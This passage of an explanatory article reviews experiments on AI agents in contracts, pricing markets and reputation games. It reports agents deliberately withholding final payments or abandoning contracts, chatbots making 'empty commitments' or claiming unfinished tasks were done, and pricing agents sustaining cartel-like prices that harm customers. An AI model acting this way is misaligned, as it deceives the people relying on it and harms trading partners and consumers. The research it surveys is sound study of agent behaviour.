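Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol earned about $5 more than the program by breaking contracts more often. Gemini also broke more contracts than the program but earned less, so some of its breaches probably came from poor planning. The program itself occasionally failed when too few ingredients arrived.

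GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the customer, had the highest rate of unprovoked breach, at 90% of contracts. It typically paid on time for ten weeks and then withheld the last payment, after the caterer had delivered everything. It ended with an average of $366.10 in food value and remaining money, against $343.80 for the program. It still kept to the contract in 83% of its turns, about the rate that missing one payment in six would give. A reputation system that recorded only the share of payments made on time would make this customer look fairly reliable.

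Backward induction predicts the missing last payment, but it also predicts that the rest of the contract would unravel. The conditional complier doesn't reason this way, so GPT-5.6 Sol could cheat at the end without putting the earlier deliveries at risk. A different payment schedule would only change which side could cheat at the end. If the customer had to pay everything by week 9, the caterer could keep the money and skip the week 10 delivery.

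### When the supplier stops

Caterers tended to break contracts for a different reason. Sajja and colleagues describe a Claude Opus 5 caterer that delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. It then stopped, having calculated that losing those payments would be cheaper than continuing. In the theory, the supplier whose costs jump stops for the same reason.

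Unlike that supplier, the caterer couldn't ask for a higher price, because the experimenters allowed no messages after the two sides had signed, and they told the agents so. If messages had been allowed, some of these breaches might instead have been requests for relief, which the customer might have granted. Sajja and colleagues list renegotiation among the subjects for future work. Their figures show how often agents break a contract they can't reopen, but many commercial contracts can be reopened.

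Sajja and colleagues found that making contracts easier to fulfill hardly changed how often agents breached them. They varied the chance that a careful caterer could meet every term from 55% to 95%, and also tested contracts that let the caterer substitute dishes, make up a shortfall in the next delivery or accept a lower payment for it. The result isn't surprising for the customer, because easier deliveries don't reduce the temptation to withhold the last payment.

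The agents were better at protecting themselves. When their partner never performed, they broke off in 89.5% to 100% of the contracts in which they had the chance. But Claude was slow to break off as a caterer, and lost an average of $19.60 on ingredients for a customer that never paid.

Sajja and colleagues got similar results when they changed the story to hotel cleaning or computer hosting. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which might behave differently.

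### What instructions changed

In all these experiments, the instructions encouraged agents to put their own payoff first. The game prompts told them to maximize their outcome. ContractSim's prompts told them to perform the contract in the way that maximized their profit or private value, but didn't specify what to do if performing it would reduce that profit or value. An agent that withheld the last payment may have been following a plausible reading of its instructions, and businesses could well give their agents similar instructions.

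Sajja and colleagues then added a sentence or two to the prompt. In one version, they told the agent to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead so it wouldn't be forced to. In another, they told it that it was in a repeated game and might lose future contracts with the same partner if it breached. Both versions sharply reduced breaches, to between 2.8% and 13.1% of contracts. Advice to plan ahead and consider several possible outcomes had no significant effect by itself, so the improvement probably didn't come just from more careful planning.

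The agents earned less when they kept their contracts. With both additions, customers' earnings fell to around what the conditional complier earned. Only Gemini stayed above that level, because it continued to break contracts. Caterers earned much less than the program, which suggests that they weren't very good at making a profit within the terms. The program earned $49.00 on average and broke only 2.8% of its contracts, so the agents didn't have to lose so much money by keeping theirs.

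The experiment included no later contract, so the agents were responding only to the mention of future business. A principal could get the same effect by truthfully telling its agent that it expects to deal with the partner again. But a principal that wants the extra profit can leave that sentence out, and its trading partners won't see the prompt.

If there really were future contracts, the customer would need very little patience to pay in full. Sajja and colleagues prove that repetition can sustain compliance when both sides see every breach, and their formula for the lowest δ that sustains it is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.6 Sol earned about $22 more by withholding payment than a complying customer would have. It earned $166 more than the $200 it would have had without a contract. If no other breach would have earned it more, the lowest δ is 22/166, or about 0.13. This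 means that a 13% chance of another such contract would have made it worth paying the last bill.

But the proof relies on the grim trigger, and a caterer that earns a good profit from the customer would be tempted to take the customer back. A threat to demand the missing payment plus a fine before signing again would be more believable.

### Promises an agent could never have kept

Agents sometimes break agreements without choosing to. In a preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, Sajja and colleagues judged 93.6% of the customers' breaches to be deliberate, but only 55.6% of the caterers'. A caterer can run short of an ingredient such as mozzarella, whereas a customer decides how much to pay. To an outside observer, a caterer that has run out of ingredients looks much like one that has decided to stop honouring the agreement.

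In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for promises of later action that nothing in the agent's setup can carry out. For example, a chatbot may say "I'll remind you tomorrow" when it runs only in reply to a message and cannot schedule anything. It may also promise to send an email without having an email tool, or promise that a colleague will call when it cannot contact one.

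Tang and colleagues tested this with 293 requests, such as to remember an allergy or to report when a job had finished. They varied whether the agent had tools for scheduling, for remembering things between conversations or for passing requests to a person. They counted empty commitments as failures, along with two related errors: claiming that a task was done when it wasn't, and promising something possible without using the tool that would make it happen.

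When they had no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open models failed in 45.9% of their replies. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, mostly because it asked questions or admitted what it couldn't do. Even with the right tool, every model sometimes made the promise and didn't use the tool. The 4.4% may be less reliable than the other figure, because GPT-6.1 Sol also graded the replies. The experiment used requests to an assistant rather than deals between firms, and the experimenters wrote more than half of the requests from templates. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a mill's agent would promise a delivery it had no way to arrange.

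If the mill's agent says it will ship an extra tonne on Friday but can't place the order, no threat from the bakery will get the flour delivered. A penalty can still help by giving the mill a reason to fix its agent. The mill is also better placed to catch the mistake, because the bakery sees the agent's reply but usually not its setup. Tang and colleagues show that software can detect an empty commitment from the reply and the setup alone, before anyone relies on the promise.

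The simplest remedy, telling the agent when it would run and what it could remember, nearly halved the small models' failures when they had no tools. It did not help when they had a scheduler but didn't use it. Telling the agent to either use the right tool or say no prevented most failures, but the agent then refused more requests that it could have handled. For the mill, that could mean turning away an order it was able to fill. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones prevented even more failures and caused fewer needless refusals.

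## Experiments: do agents punish a partner who cheats?

A deal can run smoothly for months without anyone being ready to enforce it. If the mill ships proper flour every Monday, its agent may be avoiding retaliation or just following a habit. The delivery record looks the same either way, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. To find out whether the buyer's agent would retaliate, an experimenter has to have the mill cheat and watch how the buyer's agent responds.

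ContractSim included a crude version of this test, in which agents ended at least 89.5% of contracts with a partner that never performed. But a customer saves money immediately when it stops paying for food it never receives, so it has a reason to stop other than punishing the partner. It is harder to know how an agent would respond to a single breach by a partner that otherwise behaves well, and whether that response would hurt the partner enough to deter it from cheating.

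Researchers have studied this most closely in price-fixing. A cartel is a deal between sellers to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Each seller could earn more by undercutting the others, so the deal needs something to prevent that, as the mill's deal with the bakery does. The same mechanisms sustain both useful and harmful deals, so an agent that reliably punishes a cheating supplier could also help enforce a cartel.

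### Forcing a seller to undercut

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested sellers in a simulated market. Two sellers each pay $1 per unit, set prices at the same time and then see both prices. Customers shift toward the cheaper seller. The competitive price, at which neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, is $1.47. The monopoly price, which gives the highest joint profit, is about $1.93.

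The experimenters copy a running market, including each agent's history and notes. They force one agent to cut its price for a single period in one copy and leave the other copy alone. Language models choose their words partly at random, so both copies use the same random seeds, which are numbers that fix those choices. Any later difference should come from the cut. When Tran and Yu ran two copies without a cut, models they ran on their own machines gave the same answer in 94–98% of calls. OpenAI's models, which they could reach only through the company's servers, did so in 23–45%, so those results are noisier.

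Suppose both sellers charge $1.81 in two copies of the same market, and the experimenters make seller A charge $1.63 for one period in one copy. If seller B charges $1.63 in the next period of that copy but still charges $1.81 in the other, B has matched the whole cut. If B charges $1.81 in both, it has ignored the cut.

One unit of profit here is what a seller earns per period at the competitive price. A gains 0.18 units in the period when it cuts its price. If A then goes back to $1.81 while B matches the cut for one period, A loses 0.44, which is worth 0.42 today at a δ of 0.95. Cheating therefore leaves A 0.24 worse off. At these prices, one period of matching deters any seller whose δ is above about 0.4.

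Even a seller that cares only about this period's profit lowers its price when its rival does, without meaning to punish, by roughly 30 to 45 cents for each dollar the rival cuts. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is clearly larger than that and the cheater doesn't profit from the cut.

The table gives their main results for sellers paired with copies of themselves. Qwen3 is a family of open language models, and the 0.6B version is very small. The forced cut was 10%, except in the first two rows, where it was the most profitable cut for that period.

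| Seller | Usual price | Rival's cut per $1 of the cheat's cut | Cheat's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning program | about $1.80 | $1.30 | −0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B, told to punish | $1.93 | $1.72 | −2.19 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against its own copies | $1.50 | $0.00 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against tit-for-tat | $2.00 | $0.00 | +0.39 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a cheat (first run) | $2.00 | $1.00 | −0.18 |
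| GPT-5.2 | varied | $1.01 | unclear |

The second row checks the method. Tran and Yu told the agents in that row to hold the monopoly price and answer any price cut with a period at the competitive price, and the agents did so. Instructions can therefore produce punishment, at least when agents can see each other's moves. In a separate trading experiment, agents that saw only the market's total orders punished in response to random noise and showed no clear response to real cheating.

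### Programs that learn by trial and error

Unlike language models, Q-learning programs keep a table of the estimated value of each price after every pair of previous prices, and update it over millions of periods. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues reported that such programs learned to charge high prices. When the experimenters forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival cut its own price, and then both prices rose again. Many readers took this as proof that pricing software could learn to run a cartel.

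Tran and Yu got the same result, but they also forced a seller to raise its price. A higher price sends customers to the rival, so the rival has nothing to punish. The Q-learners still cut their prices, by about as much as they did after a price cut. They seem to react to any departure from the pattern they have learned. This reaction deters undercutting, which still loses money, but it also deters a seller from raising its price.

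*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) more broadly disputes that these price wars are punishment. It cites work in which strategies that were not equilibria produced the same pattern. A full test would have to check every way one seller could depart from its strategy. Researchers have done this with two possible prices, but Calvano's market has 15, which allows too many departures to enumerate. High prices can also arise without punishment if programs that learn side by side make correlated errors about what each price is worth.

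Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used another learning method, in which programs can set any price rather than choose from a short list. In 36% of simulations, the programs learned punishments that made a one-period departure unprofitable.

Tran and Yu's trading market is a clearer case of cooperation without the threat of punishment. Two traders privately know what an asset is worth, and the more they order, the more the price moves against them. A cartel would have both order less. Q-learning traders went 86% of the way from competitive trading to the cartel's level, yet neither reacted when the other cheated, and cheating gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. Programs trained to ignore the future, which later punishment can't deter, held back even more. The cause was a learning error in which the programs gave up too soon on large orders because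 these sometimes lost money by chance.

### What a training partner teaches

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned more. What the models learned depended on the partner they trained with.

Models trained against copies of themselves learned to charge their cost plus 50 cents, whatever the rival did. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, the 0.6B model still added 50 cents, though the competitive markup was now $4.73. A copy never cheats systematically, so this training did not reward the model for responding to its rival's price.

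The next partner was a tit-for-tat program, which always charges whatever the model charged in the previous period. Undercutting it wins customers for one period and loses them in the next, so the model learned to keep its price high. When two models trained this way were paired, both charged $2, but neither responded to a price cut by the other, so a model that cheated would have gained 0.39. This happened in all three training runs.

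The third partner was a program that charged the monopoly price but undercut by 10–25% about half the time. The model learned to match the cuts. Paired with a copy, it also charged $2 and earned almost exactly the same profit as the pair trained against tit-for-tat, so a firm that watched only prices and profits could not tell which of the two models it had deployed. But this pair matched a 10% cut in full, and in the first run the cheater lost 0.18. When Tran and Yu paired one model of each kind, the cheater lost 0.49 against the model that matched cuts and gained 0.40 against the other.

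Matching produced an enforced cartel in only four of nine training runs, two of them narrowly. Prices collapsed in two others, and in the remaining three the sellers kept prices high, but a seller could profit from a 10% cut. At a price of $2, the cut gains 0.395 and a matched cut loses 0.434 in the next period, so matching deters only a seller whose discount factor δ is above 0.91. If the sellers instead take turns cutting, the one who cheated is 0.20 ahead after the nine periods that Tran and Yu counted, but would end 0.18 behind if the exchange went on forever. Whether the cut is profitable in such pairs therefore depends partly on how many periods are counted.

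Enforcement was weak even where it worked. In the first run, agents profited from cuts of up to 5% even though their partners matched them, and only larger cuts reliably lost money. Enforcement also weakened when nobody cheated. After Tran and Yu trained the first run's model further against copies of itself, a 10% cut became slightly profitable.

The models never learned to answer the cheating program's price cuts with a price war, meaning a price at least 10 cents below both the competitive price and the program's own price. When a model did this, the program stopped cheating for ten periods. A price war cost 27% of a period's competitive profit, but a model that started one after each cut would have earned 5% more than a model that matched the cut. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, and in each run the model tried a price war just 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 chances.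 Q-learners try every price, and 49 of 50 learned to respond with a price war, though they needed thirty times as much experience.

Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten answers in the training with price wars. All four models learned to wage them, but three did so mostly in situations similar to those they had practiced. At their usual price of $2, those three matched a 10% price cut once, and the cut was profitable.

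### Agents that write about price wars

Most businesses would probably give an existing model written instructions rather than train their own. Tran and Yu tested nine pricing agents set up this way, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller maximizing current profit would have matched only 37% of it. Yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, so being able to punish did not guarantee a cartel. The other eight agents ran on open models, so the one-in-nine result may understate how often the strongest commercial models would punish.

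GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and wrote itself rules such as "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". Tran and Yu restarted one of its cartel-like sessions with the same history and the same written plans, but told it that only the current period's profit counted. It then followed 40% of a cut, about as much as would maximize its profit for that period. The plans affected its response only when future profit counted, which fits the theory of repeated deals, though this check used only four forced cuts in one session.

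Open models wrote about price wars in up to 16% of their responses but never waged one. This weakens an earlier argument that language models punish each other. According to Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Sara Fish and two colleagues made that argument for GPT-4. They found that agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did and often wrote about avoiding price wars. When the researchers inserted such worries into an agent's notes, it charged more.

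Inserting the worry is a good test of whether fear of a price war keeps prices up. It doesn't show that the rival would fight one, and Tran and Yu's models trained against tit-for-tat are an example of fear without a threat. The price pattern is also ambiguous, because an open model that Tran and Yu told to care only about the current period produced it too, and more strongly than GPT-4 had.

How high prices go depends on the model. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the prompt that had produced GPT-4's highest prices, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% of runs ended above the monopoly price. When Garra told the model in the prompt that undercutting wins sales, the average price fell below the competitive price.

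### Partners with different patience or models

In the experiments so far, sellers mostly faced copies of themselves, but firms will often choose different models and give them different goals. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied these conditions in a similar market, using a DeepSeek reasoning model and setting its patience through the prompt.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
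|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one caring only about the current period | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, the other doesn't | 7% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8%, never settled |
| Larger and smaller models, both patient | 21% |
| Five patient agents | 3%, never settled |

Theory predicts that some differences between sellers will matter. In Keppo and colleagues' model, where both sellers use the grim trigger, a seller that is less likely to be caught needs more patience to stay honest. With the payoffs of the mill's game, halving the chance of detection raises the lowest δ that keeps a seller honest from 1/2 to 2/3. A difference in size between the AI models did little harm, because the larger one tended to set the price and the smaller one followed.

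But the experiment measured prices and never forced a breach, so it can't establish that punishment kept prices high. One result suggests that something other than punishment also raised them. In the model, a cartel is impossible if one seller cares only about the current period, because that seller can't be deterred. The agents still charged 10% more than the competitive price in that case. Keppo and colleagues reply that high prices harm customers, whatever causes them. That is a fair reason for a regulator to measure prices, but a bakery that wants to know whether its agent would punish a partner for breaking a contract needs an experiment that forces a breach.

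### Learned collusion as a punishment code

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) describes learned collusion as a simple penal code, a concept the economist Dilip Abreu introduced in 1988. The mill's week of penance has the same form. A simple penal code lists one path for normal play and one punishment path per player. If only one player departs from the current path, everyone switches to that player's punishment path. If several depart at once, play continues as before. The whole plan must be a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

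Sivachandran and Paleja assume, without proving it, that colluding Q-learners follow such a code. They try to remove the punishment by penalizing each program during training for behaving differently after a rival's apparent defection than after its cooperation. The penalty alone lowered prices only part of the way to the competitive level. They also trained the programs on invented experiences in which undercutting went unpunished, which had little effect alone. Using both methods lowered prices from about $1.82 to the competitive $1.47.

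An agent trained this way to ignore cheating would also be useless for protecting an honest contract. Sivachandran and Paleja point out that a designer can choose which actions count as defection, and so remove only the harmful kinds of coordination, but the designer must know in advance which kinds are harmful. Another approach is to penalize the outcome and leave the agents' responses unchanged. Garra found that charging sellers the expected damages for high prices brought prices close to the competitive level, while a warning in the prompt helped less.

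### Whether there is anything to bargain away

The grim trigger can be written as a penal code but is not renegotiation-proof. Collusion that sellers learn could therefore be enforced by a penal code and still collapse once the sellers could talk.

Renegotiation theory studies whether the parties to a deal would agree to waive a punishment. The models trained against their own copies or against tit-for-tat, which are many of the agents here, don't punish cheating in the first place. A deal with one of them lasts only until the partner discovers that it can cheat without apologizing or offering anything.

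The agents that learned to punish mostly learned a kind of punishment that should be fairly hard to bargain away. In the $1.81 example, B earns an extra 0.18 while it matches the cut, provided that A has gone back to $1.81. Like the bakery during the mill's week of penance, B would lose by forgiving. If the sellers could pay each other, A could pay B between 0.18 and 0.44 to skip the punishment, but A would still lose money by cheating unless the payment was close to 0.18. The models learned to match cuts for the same reason. The cheating program always returned to the monopoly price, so matching immediately raised their profits.

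The price war is more vulnerable because it costs money to wage. An agent that believed its rival's promise to behave would call it off.

None of the pricing agents received an offer to call off a punishment, because they could communicate only through their prices. A Q-learner couldn't have processed such an offer, and once it stops learning, its table fixes its responses. Tran and Yu let some of their trading agents send one short message per period. Agents running on Qwen3-8B proposed acting together in about four-fifths of their messages, but they never threatened each other, and no breach drew a response, so there was no punishment to call off.

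GPT-5.2 would be a better subject, since it punishes cheating and can read an apology. The same method would work if the experimenter forced the price cut in both copies of the market but let the cheating agent ask for forgiveness in only one. If GPT-5.2 matched the cut only in the copy without the request, the request would have removed the punishment that deters cheating.

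## Experiments: repeated partners, public records and gossip

An agent that never retaliates might still avoid a partner with a bad record, which could deter cheating without a damaging fight. Researchers have tested whether AI agents treat partners according to their records. They have also compared public records with keeping the same partner and with signing binding terms.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

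*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. The prompts told each model to maximize its own points. They used neutral labels for the moves and left out the names of the games, so a model couldn't rely on having seen the name before.

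The models played four games in which everyone does well by cooperating but each player is tempted not to. Two were the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the mill's game, and a public goods game for three players. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus $2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus $2. Both would earn $5 by naming $5, but each gains by naming a slightly lower price, and the only stable outcome is $2 each. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a partner decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does, but a partner that takes the money and keeps everything gets 20.

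When the models played each game only once, the newer ones almost always defected, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms.

*Repetition.* Agents kept the same partners, saw the last three rounds and knew that there was an 80% chance of another round.

In the reputation setting, agents met new partners each round and saw what those partners had done in their last three rounds. In a higher-order version, agents also saw how those partners' past partners had behaved.

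Under mediation, agents could let a program move for them. Each agent proposed a rule for the program, they all voted, and each then decided whether to delegate. A good rule for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. With this rule, delegating is never worse than playing independently. If the other player delegates, delegating too earns 2, while defecting alone earns 1 because the program then defects as well. If the other player doesn't delegate, the program defects, which is the best reply anyway.

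*Contracts.* Agents proposed contracts with payments tied to each move and voted on the proposals. The winning contract took effect only if everyone signed it. Suppose the contract makes a defector pay the other player 2. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 3 − 2 = 1 and cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 and defecting earns 1, because the two payments cancel. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does.

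The table gives average earnings on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| First-order reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
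| Higher-order reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts and mediation did best on average, which makes sense because they change the payoffs in the same round and don't rely on anyone's patience or memory. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the game closest to a deal between a mill and a bakery, repetition did nearly as well without an outside enforcer. Repetition did much worse in the public goods game, where a player can't punish one free-rider without also hurting the third player.

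Some models did much better under contracts than others, which the overall averages don't show. The Gemini model that doesn't reason averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, so some of its gains came at its partners' expense. Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. In the public goods game, Claude's average was below what it would have earned if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between runs. When games were repeated, all six models averaged between 0.50 and 0.65. A principal whose agent is bad at judging contracts may therefore prefer a repeated deal, even though contracts produce more in total.

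### When principals switch to better-earning models

Principals will probably replace agents that earn too little. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models. Over 1,000 steps, they increased the shares of the models that earned more against the current mix and reduced the shares of the rest.

With no mechanism, average earnings fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because selection removed the more cooperative models. With repetition, earnings rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediation or contracts they reached 1.00 after rounding. The same selection that removes cooperative agents from one-off games therefore favors them when cooperation raises their earnings. In one public goods example with contracts, Qwen ranked second best in the original mix of models but second worst in the final one, so a model's success can depend on having weak partners.

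This exercise only changed the shares of six existing models and didn't allow for a new agent designed to exploit the cooperative ones. Tewolde and colleagues also couldn't run it for reputation, because an agent's results there depend on a whole changing group and can't be broken down into separate matches between models. So it is unclear whether the same pressure would make public records work better.

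### A good record earned little

Agents punished partners with bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. Surprisingly, they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

Indirect reciprocity works only if a good record is worth having, and in Friedman and Resnick's model traders must also treat newcomers worse than established partners. These agents treated newcomers better. If the pattern held in a market where traders could change names freely, even an honest trader might do better by abandoning its record.

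Timing may explain this result, which would be less worrying. All the agents started at the same time, so partners lacked a history only in the first round. By later rounds, agents had often met defectors and may have become warier of everyone. Adding newcomers halfway through would show whether agents really prefer partners without a record.

The agents' explanations suggest that they found records hard to use. GPT-5.2 classified the explanations and found doubts about other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of those given under reputation. Agents sometimes cited returning a partner's good or bad behavior as a reason under repetition, but not under reputation.

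More information didn't help either. In theory, an agent needs higher-order records to tell a cheat from a trader that was punishing one. Yet average earnings were lower with these records, at 0.23 compared with 0.32. Nearly two-thirds of that gap comes from the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues also ran the prisoner's dilemma with five combinations of memory length and chance of another round. The higher-order version did better in two and worse in three, so the evidence that extra information does harm is weak. Wei and colleagues found that richer information made language models more punitive, which also suggests harm.

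With first-order records in the prisoner's dilemma, agents averaged 1.54 points when there was a 70% chance of another round, but only 1.32 when there was a 90% chance. This is odd, because a reputation should matter more when the future is longer. Under repetition, scores showed no clear trend as that chance rose.

### What the equilibrium proof leaves open

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, higher-order reputation, mediation and contracts can each support full cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that players are patient enough in the first two cases. The proof uses strategies similar to grim trigger, which parties that can talk would want to abandon after a breach, so it doesn't show that cooperation would survive renegotiation.

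In the proof for reputation, everyone starts with a good label. A player that departs from the plan when all its partners have good labels gets a bad one permanently, and everyone then defects against it. In the prisoner's dilemma, restoring the cheat's good label would benefit the cheat and everyone who might meet it, so the whole group would have reason to agree to it. It would be harder for one partner to forgive the cheat without the rest of the group. If the two promised to cooperate for a round, breaking the promise wouldn't change either one's label, so both would be tempted to defect.

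The proof also assumes that players can see the whole history, while the agents saw only three rounds. For limited histories, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which no player gains by departing from the plan but the threats behind it may be empty. The agents also couldn't talk between rounds, so they couldn't ask a partner for forgiveness. Under mediation and contracts, the penalty applies at once, so nobody can waive it later as long as the terms can't be reopened.

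### From the donor game to gossip

Much of the interest in reputation among language model agents goes back to an experiment in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), which used models that are now long out of date. In its donor game, one agent can give up some of its resources, and a randomly chosen recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, but a donor can see how the recipient has recently behaved. Twelve agents played twelve rounds, and the six that finished with the most resources went on to the next generation. Six new agents joined them and wrote their own strategies after reading those of the survivors.

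Over ten generations, groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate and ended up with much more than groups running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than groups running on GPT-4o. Only the Claude groups benefited from being able to pay to punish others. The Claude agents also began to consider how a recipient's own past recipients had behaved. This kind of higher-order information didn't help in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment. But groups running on the same model sometimes developed very differently.

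Tewolde and colleagues later mixed different models, pointing out that the donor game had matched models only with copies of themselves. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the central record and let agents inform each other. They also objected that the earlier game had a fixed number of rounds, which in theory rules out cooperation. The objection is weaker than it seems, because Vallinder and Hughes didn't tell their agents how many rounds there would be.

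In Zhu and colleagues' version, a donation costs the donor c and gives the recipient a larger benefit, b. Only those two see what the donor does. The recipient then posts a message about it for everyone to read, in one of five tones that range from praise to criticism. In the next round the donor becomes a recipient, with a different partner. If future donors will help only those with good reports, paying c now brings b one round later, so giving is worthwhile when

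δb ≥ c.

The agents pursued only their own interests, and the prompts described a game with no final round and a δ of 0.99. The table shows how often they donated.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
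| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Averages for the last three models varied considerably across the five runs, but gossip increased cooperation for every model, and for most of them the increase was large.

The reasoning models seem to have cooperated because it benefited them. When the game had a known last round, they mostly refused to donate even with gossip, as backward induction predicts, while some of the simpler chat models donated anyway. Cooperation generally increased with δ, especially among the reasoning models. This is encouraging for repeated deals with no fixed end, but it suggests that such agents would stop cooperating once they knew the end was near.

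Zhu and colleagues also tried to disrupt the gossip. In one test, they added an agent that always kept its resources and never posted. The others gave it less and less as complaints spread. In another test, two attackers never donated, praised each other and posted false complaints about everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, partly because they compared the messages with their own experience.

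Nobody tested whether a donor could buy a good report. In this game the recipient never meets the donor again and gains nothing by reporting honestly, so a small payment might be enough to keep it quiet.

### Agents that choose their partners

Reputation also worked well in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which tested RepuNet, a system of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. After each meeting, an agent described its partner in a sentence or two, gave it a score from −1 to 1, and decided whether to keep it as a contact. Agents also rated how they thought others saw them. They could pass on praise or complaints about other agents, and could drop a contact after hearing a complaint about it.

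Ren and colleagues tested the system in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving program and an investment game in which a trustee could break its promise to share the proceeds. They then removed parts of the system. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
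| Ratings only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Adding gossip to ratings raised cooperation by only two to four percentage points. Without gossip, an agent could rate only the partners it had met, so most of the improvement in cooperation came from agents remembering their own dealings and choosing partners accordingly. This is closer to direct reciprocity than to public reputation. Gossip may also have done little to warn agents about bad partners, since about 90% of it was positive in the energy-saving program.

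Agents received ratings and a choice of contacts together, and no version gave them ratings but assigned their partners at random, so it is hard to know which mattered more. Choice of contacts could matter by itself, since a bakery that can leave a bad mill doesn't need to punish it, and a mill that nobody keeps as a contact gets few chances to cheat.

### Why records worked in some experiments and not others

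The three designs differ in several ways at once.

| | Tewolde and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an agent reads | A list of past moves | Written verdicts and its own memories | Its own ratings, and gossip |
| Partners | Random | Random, never the same one twice | Partly chosen |
| Stated goal | Own points | Own long-term gain | Selfish for some agents, prosocial for others |
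| Future | 80% chance of another round | No final round, δ of 0.99 | Many rounds in the same group |
| Models | Six in one experiment | One per group | One per group |

The best-supported explanation is that judgments are easier to use than lists of moves. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, an agent saw entries with neutral labels and had to work out which moves were fair and whether a defection was justified. A gossip message gave the next donor both the facts and a judgment, and repeated judgments could establish a norm. Zhu and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the messages with a 1 or a 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the numbers. It recovered somewhat when the prompt defined 1 as good and 0 as bad, but several models still cooperated less than they had with written messages.

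Other parts of the prompts in Zhu and colleagues' study may also have encouraged cooperation, but they probably weren't its main cause. Before each move, the agents reviewed what they knew and reflected on how to serve their own interests, and some prompts explained what game theory predicts. When the researchers removed the reflections or the theory, only some of the weaker models cooperated less. In Ren and colleagues' study, the prosocial agents could have made early cooperation more likely, although cooperation still collapsed without the rating system.

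The length of the future is a less convincing explanation. It mattered in the gossip experiment, where an agent could expect repayment in the next round. But in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, first-order reputation worked less well when another round was more likely, so a longer future alone probably wouldn't have made it succeed.

The mixture of models is harder to rule out. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative players may be enough to undermine cooperation for everyone when partners keep changing. Groups that run on a single model are less likely to have this problem, since their members should interpret events similarly, but real markets will have many models. A useful next experiment would give Tewolde and colleagues' mixed agents written verdicts and leave everything else unchanged.

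### A saboteur at the table

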